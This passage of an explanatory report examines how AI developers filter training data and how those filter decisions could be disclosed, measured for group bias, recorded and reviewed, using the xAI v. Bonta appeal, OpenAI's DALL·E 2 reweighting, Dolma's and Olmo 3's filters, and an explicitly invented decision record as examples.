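xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. On 22 July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of transparency. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs to know more about these systems and that disclosure laws can help users make informed choices. The appeal was still under way when Orr wrote about it on 29 October.

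If the company won its appeal, the public would lose little information about filters, since a developer can meet the ninth heading of California's law with one vague sentence. The appeal matters more for future laws. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that a broad ruling for the company could undo other transparency laws and prevent new ones. A state might then be unable to require developers to publish thresholds or removal rates. Meanwhile, the company has published a California summary and at least two for the EU. The AI Accountability Lab gave the company's Grok 4.5 summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, slightly better overall than Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.

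### What open projects publish

Most of the best grades in the AI Accountability Lab's tracker went to open projects. Two small models from the French company Pleias received A+ for both transparency and usefulness. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, received A for transparency and A+ for usefulness, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 received B+ for both.

Open corpora also let outsiders examine a filter in much more detail than any summary would. With DCLM's raw pool and filter code, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the filter, change the threshold and see which pages it drops. Researchers can download C4 with and without the pages its word list removed and compare the two versions. They can do the same with FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

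| What an outsider wants to know | From the EU filings of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | From DCLM's release |
|---|---|---|
| Which quality classifier the developer used | No | Yes |
| Where the developer set the threshold | No | Yes |
| What share of the text was removed | No | Yes |
| Whose writing was removed | No | Only after an audit |

These projects risk less by being open. DCLM's team built its corpus so that others could compare filters, and it has no chatbot to protect from competitors, so its example doesn't prove that OpenAI could publish as much without hurting its business. But some companies also publish a good deal. NVIDIA, which sells chips to people who train models, described how it built Nemotron-CC, and Reflection explained many of the thresholds and tests behind Beam.

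Publishing a filter's code doesn't guarantee that anyone has measured its effects on different groups. DCLM's team chose its filter by benchmark scores, and Deas and colleagues later measured how little African American Language the filtered corpus contained. They could not have made the same measurement for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

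## How a filter decision can be recorded and reviewed

A developer can check a filter's effects before anyone outside asks. In 2022, OpenAI checked the filter it had used for DALL·E 2, a system that makes pictures from text, and found that the filter had made the training data less balanced between women and men.

### How OpenAI examined its image filter

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company wanted to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It trained classifiers to find these pictures and set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant removing many harmless pictures too, reasoning that a developer can teach a model new things later but can hardly make it forget. O'Brien and colleagues later made the same choice when filtering out material on dangerous biology.

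To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with and without the removed pictures. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. But when staff asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered one drew almost nobody else. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers might be biased as well. It then measured the problem and corrected it in four steps:

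1. Staff counted chosen words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. From equal starting numbers, that leaves 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man".
2. They trained another classifier on equal samples from the unfiltered and filtered collections to guess which one a picture came from.
3. They turned each guess into a weight, w = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered). A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets 0.8/0.2, or 4.
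4. They trained the filtered model further, multiplying each picture's influence by its weight.

OpenAI illustrates this with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Dogs have gone from 1/2 of the collection to 1/3, so an ideal classifier would give each dog a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and each cat a weight of (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance. OpenAI chose a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's own rule instead of broad categories such as "dog".

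With the weights applied, both words were within 1% of their original frequency, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

That was the correction's only aim, so it left any bias in the original collection, including the surplus of male chief executives. It also didn't restore the pictures the filter had removed, which were about 5% of the data and mostly harmless, so the remaining pictures of women had to stand in for the missing ones. Word counts also wouldn't reveal a loss among people whom captions rarely describe. OpenAI later added a separate technique that applies when a user asks for a picture of a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System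 Card*, on the next version, again mentions sexualised imagery of women and possible bias in the filtering classifier.

The company also removed near-identical pictures, which cut almost a quarter of the dataset. It again trained two models, and human raters slightly preferred the one trained without the copies. But its account includes no word counts for this step, even though the step removed far more pictures than the safety filter did. *FairDeDup* later found that removing near-duplicates can worsen gender bias.

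### What the Dolma team tested and wrote down

Before releasing Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier corpus, the team checked its toxicity classifier (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). They took comments from Reddit forums about particular places, kept countries with more than 50,000 comments, and compared the share the classifier flagged in each. At every threshold, any two places differed by less than 5 percentage points, which the team interpreted as "little to no bias".

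The test could easily miss a real problem. It treats everyone in a country's forum as speaking one dialect, so African American Language (AAL) is averaged in with other American English. It also assumes that people are equally toxic in every country. And if the classifier flagged 3% of comments in one country and 7% in another, the gap would still be under 5 points. Soldaini and colleagues call the forums a "crude proxy". Studies within the United States have found bias in similar classifiers. In a 2019 study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five flagged AAL as abusive more often than standard English.

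Veloso and colleagues later ran Dolma's classifier on their collection of queer slang, and it flagged 7.8% of the sentences, all of them harmless. It flagged slang used by gay men most often. They used a cut-off of 0.5, and Dolma's own cut-off of 0.4 would flag at least as many. We can't say how much of this is bias without a rate for other harmless sentences, but a test by country could not have found it.

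Dolma's language filter did better in a similar check. The team ran it on a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries, and at the chosen cut-off of 0.5 it recognised every document as English. Specialists assembled that collection, though, so it contains little of the mixed-language text that such filters misclassify on the web.

The most useful part of the team's account is its explanation of one threshold. It tried two very different settings for the toxicity filters:

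| Cut-off | Text removed | Model performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally higher |

The team chose 0.4, the setting with the worse scores, because they needed at least 2 trillion tokens. To save storage and computation, they had downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as they expected to need. The filters turned out to remove largely different text from one another, so together they removed more than the team had planned. Soldaini and colleagues say they would start with more pages next time and filter more strictly. Readers can see the options, their drawbacks, the reason for the choice and what would change it. The account doesn't name who was responsible for the decision or give figures on whose sentences each setting removed.

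### Separate thresholds by topic

Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, ranks pages by quality only within their topic, so each page is compared with more similar pages. Wettig and colleagues did much the same in their experiment. For each of the 24 topics, *Olmo 3* describes a separate curve that sets how often the model trains on pages of each rank. In the paper's example, the curve leaves out the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times.

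Each curve depends on the topic's share of the corpus, the total length of training, and a limit of seven repeats. Like Wettig and colleagues, the team chose the topic shares by testing different mixes on very small models. The resulting mix greatly increased the shares of science and software. In a larger test, scores improved on average but fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks.

The best fashion pages don't compete with physics pages, but benchmark results still determine how much space fashion gets overall. The ranking also doesn't protect dialect, since a choir post in AAL could rank last among posts about choirs. The Olmo team adopted the method because of its benchmark scores and does not present it as a fairness measure. The team's use of it shows that separate thresholds are practical at the scale of trillions of tokens.

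### Forms that developers could use

The best-known form is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses and upkeep. They include whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger collection and, if not, why not, and whether the creators removed any items, with a description if so. Another question concerns ethical review. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the form also covers whether the processing affects future uses. A conscientious developer could fully describe a filter in these answers, but no question requires the rejected options or the removal rate for each group.

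Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement includes a "curation rationale" and a description of the speakers and their language variety. Data cards, a later format from Google researchers, summarise a dataset for a wide range of readers and explain why its creators built it as they did.

ETSI, a European standards body, takes a numerical approach. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) gives formulas for 18 properties of a dataset. Coverage, for example, is

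coverage = categories present / categories required × 100%.

A sales dataset with records from eight of a country's ten regions scores 80% for regional coverage. This is a weak test for filters, because a corpus that lost 99% of its pages from one region would still score 100% as long as it kept some pages from every region. Traceability is more promising. It measures the share of important data items whose source, processing and changes the owner has documented. In ETSI's example, one item fails because its "proprietary logic" is not logged, so secrecy counts as a defect. But a developer can meet this standard by documenting what a filter does without explaining the reasons for it.

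ETSI's fairness metrics also describe the finished data. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports a trial on US census records in which 31% of men and 11% of women counted as high earners. ETSI treats the gap as a warning of bias, but it may reflect what people earned, and a single score can't show which explanation is right. A developer could learn more by calculating these metrics before and after a filter and comparing the results.

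| Form | Why the developer chose the filter | What the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | No direct question | A general description |
| Data statement | Reasons for choosing the texts | No, only who remains |
| Data card | Reasons behind the dataset in general | No standard figures by group |
| ETSI's metrics | No | No, unless the developer runs them twice |

All four describe a dataset, but a filter decision is often made months before the dataset exists. If people wait until then to record the decision, information about it is lost. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) describes asking outside experts to fill in datasheets for existing translation datasets. The project dropped every question about cleaning because the experts most likely would not know the answers.

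### A worked decision record

A decision record is a short account that the team writes when it decides how to filter data. The case below and all its figures are invented for illustration.

A company is building a general chatbot with 7 billion parameters. It keeps the top 20% of a 10-trillion-token pool by quality score, so it trains on 2 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $117,000. Management wants to halve the cost, and someone suggests keeping only the top 10%.

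The record starts with other ways to get the same saving. Training on half the tokens halves the cost however the team picks them, so the team could also take the top 10% within each topic, or a random half of what it has now.

| | Current setting | Top 10% overall | Top 10% in each topic | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $117,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 |
| Current text lost | – | 50% | 50% | 50% |
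| Lost: labelled White Mainstream English | – | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lost: labelled AAL | – | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Lost: history | – | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| Lost: home repair | – | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Lost: British sites | – | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| Lost: Nigerian sites | – | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| Small models: standard tests | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Small models: home-repair questions | 41% | 36% | 40% | 40% |
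| Small models: perplexity on AAL conversation | 60 | 74 | 70 | 63 |

For the last three rows, the team trained three 1-billion-parameter models per option on 20 billion tokens (40 billion for the current setting). Only the selection and amount of text vary between options. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly compares classifiers using one corpus and one schedule of repeats. The 12 runs cost about $2,500. Repeat runs differ by about 0.4 points on the standard tests, so the team can't tell the first three options apart on that row, but it can see that the random half does worse.

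People then read some of the pages. Two staff members look at 200 pages that the overall cut would remove and consider 110 of them useful. Because dialect detectors make so many mistakes, AAL speakers also read 300 pages labelled AAL and find that 100 really are. The overall cut would remove 62 of those 100, and the cut within topics 57. The margin of error on a share p from n pages is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

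or roughly 10 points here. So the 62 is probably a real excess over the general loss of 50%, while the 57 could be chance.

The rest of the record fits on half a page:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the top 10% within each topic |
| Reason | Same saving as the overall cut, no measurable loss on standard tests, and better answers on home repair |
| Accepted harm | Worse prediction of AAL, and probably a larger loss of Nigerian pages |
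| Dissent | A linguist on the team wanted the old threshold for a list of sites known to publish AAL writers. The owner declined for now because nobody had tested the list |
| Owner | The head of training data, by name, with authority to change the setting |
| Reopens | After six months, or earlier if the training budget doubles, the company replaces the classifier, or it launches in Nigeria |

People who disagree with the decision now have something specific to challenge. The linguist can test the list of sites before the six months are up. A doubled budget reopens the decision because larger training runs often justify a looser threshold, and a launch in Nigeria would make losing Nigerian pages more harmful.

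### Who should review, and which decisions

The data team has to do the first review, since it has the removed pages and can rerun the filter. But it also has a deadline and a budget, and will tend to approve its own work. An internal panel with no stake in the budget could ask for an option that the team left out. Soldaini and colleagues did something similar when they consulted legal and ethics experts early in the project and weighed the advice case by case.

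Gebru and colleagues point to a stricter model in medicine, where a review board and the US drug regulator examine the design of a trial, including who will take part, before it starts. Trials warrant this scrutiny because they can injure participants. Requiring prior approval for every data filter would be excessive, but a developer could reasonably require it for the few that shape a whole corpus.

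People from an affected community can tell whether a removed page is the only account of a village or a copied advert, when other reviewers may not. They can also best judge how much harm losing a good page does. They should see real removed pages and be free to publish their disagreements. Otherwise, the company may present their involvement as an endorsement. Outside auditors are the most independent, but they need access to the raw pages and the filter. A company that won't publish these could still let an auditor examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

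| Practice | Published example |
|---|---|
| Comparing groups before and after a filter | OpenAI, with caption words |
| Correcting the imbalance by reweighting | OpenAI |
| Separate thresholds by topic | *Olmo 3*, for benchmark scores |
| Advice from legal and ethics experts | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Recorded dissent and a fixed review date | None known |
| A community panel with a say over a threshold | None known |
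| An outside audit of a commercial chatbot's text filters, with access to the removed pages | None known |

Most filter settings need no panel. A full record makes sense when a change removes a lot of text, introduces a new classifier or reference set, or is likely to spread because other developers will reuse the corpus. To catch less obvious cases, the team could automatically count what each change removes by topic, region and dialect. It might write a full record whenever a group's retention rate is below 80% of the overall rate. In the invented case, the overall cut would trigger this for AAL (70%) and home repair (76%) but not for Nigerian sites (86%). Someone would still have to choose and defend the 80% threshold.

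### Objections

Review uses up some of the money that the filter saves. Suppose the readers in the invented case cost $2,000 and the staff who count and write cost $2,400. With the test models, the total is $6,900, or 12% of the saving. Spending that much on review would make no sense for a training run that costs $5,000. But the cost of review grows much more slowly than the cost of training. Halving the cost of the $2.75 million run behind the largest Olmo 3 model would save nearly $1.4 million, and $6,900 is half a percent of that.

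Unreliable group labels are a more serious difficulty. If nobody had read the 300 pages, the team would know only that the overall cut removes 65% of pages labelled AAL and that a third of the labels are right. If the filter removed half of the mislabelled pages, it removed 95% of the real AAL. If it removed three-quarters of them, it removed only 45% of the real AAL, less than the average for all text. The same 65% could therefore result from a filter with a severe bias against AAL or from one with none. The team can narrow this down with modest effort by reading a sample or by testing the filter on texts whose writers are known. For small groups, even a large random sample may contain too few pages to estimate the effect, and the record should then state that it is unknown.

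Equal removal rates may also be the wrong aim. Take 1,000 pages from each of two regions, with 800 useful pages in the first and 500 in the second. A perfect filter would remove 20% of one and 50% of the other without losing a single useful page. A better measure is

wrongful removal rate = useful pages removed / all useful pages,

which is zero for both regions. It needs people to judge usefulness, and they will disagree. Equal rates also preserve whatever imbalance the web started with, as OpenAI's reweighting preserved the male chief executives. A developer who wants a model to understand a rarely written dialect may have to keep a larger share of it than of anything else. For this reason the invented record reports removal rates but sets no target for them.

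The best-supported objection is that paperwork becomes routine. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined how fully people document public datasets. People were most thorough about a dataset's purpose and least thorough about how they had collected and processed it, often giving no information at all. Gebru and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the form because filling it in is supposed to make people think.

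A company could make empty records harder to write by refusing to run a new filter until its record contains a rejected option, a measured loss and a name. It could also have someone outside the team rerun a few randomly chosen measurements each year. Staff would probably still learn to invent weak alternatives to reject. Nobody can know how often this would happen until a developer tries such a scheme and publishes the results.
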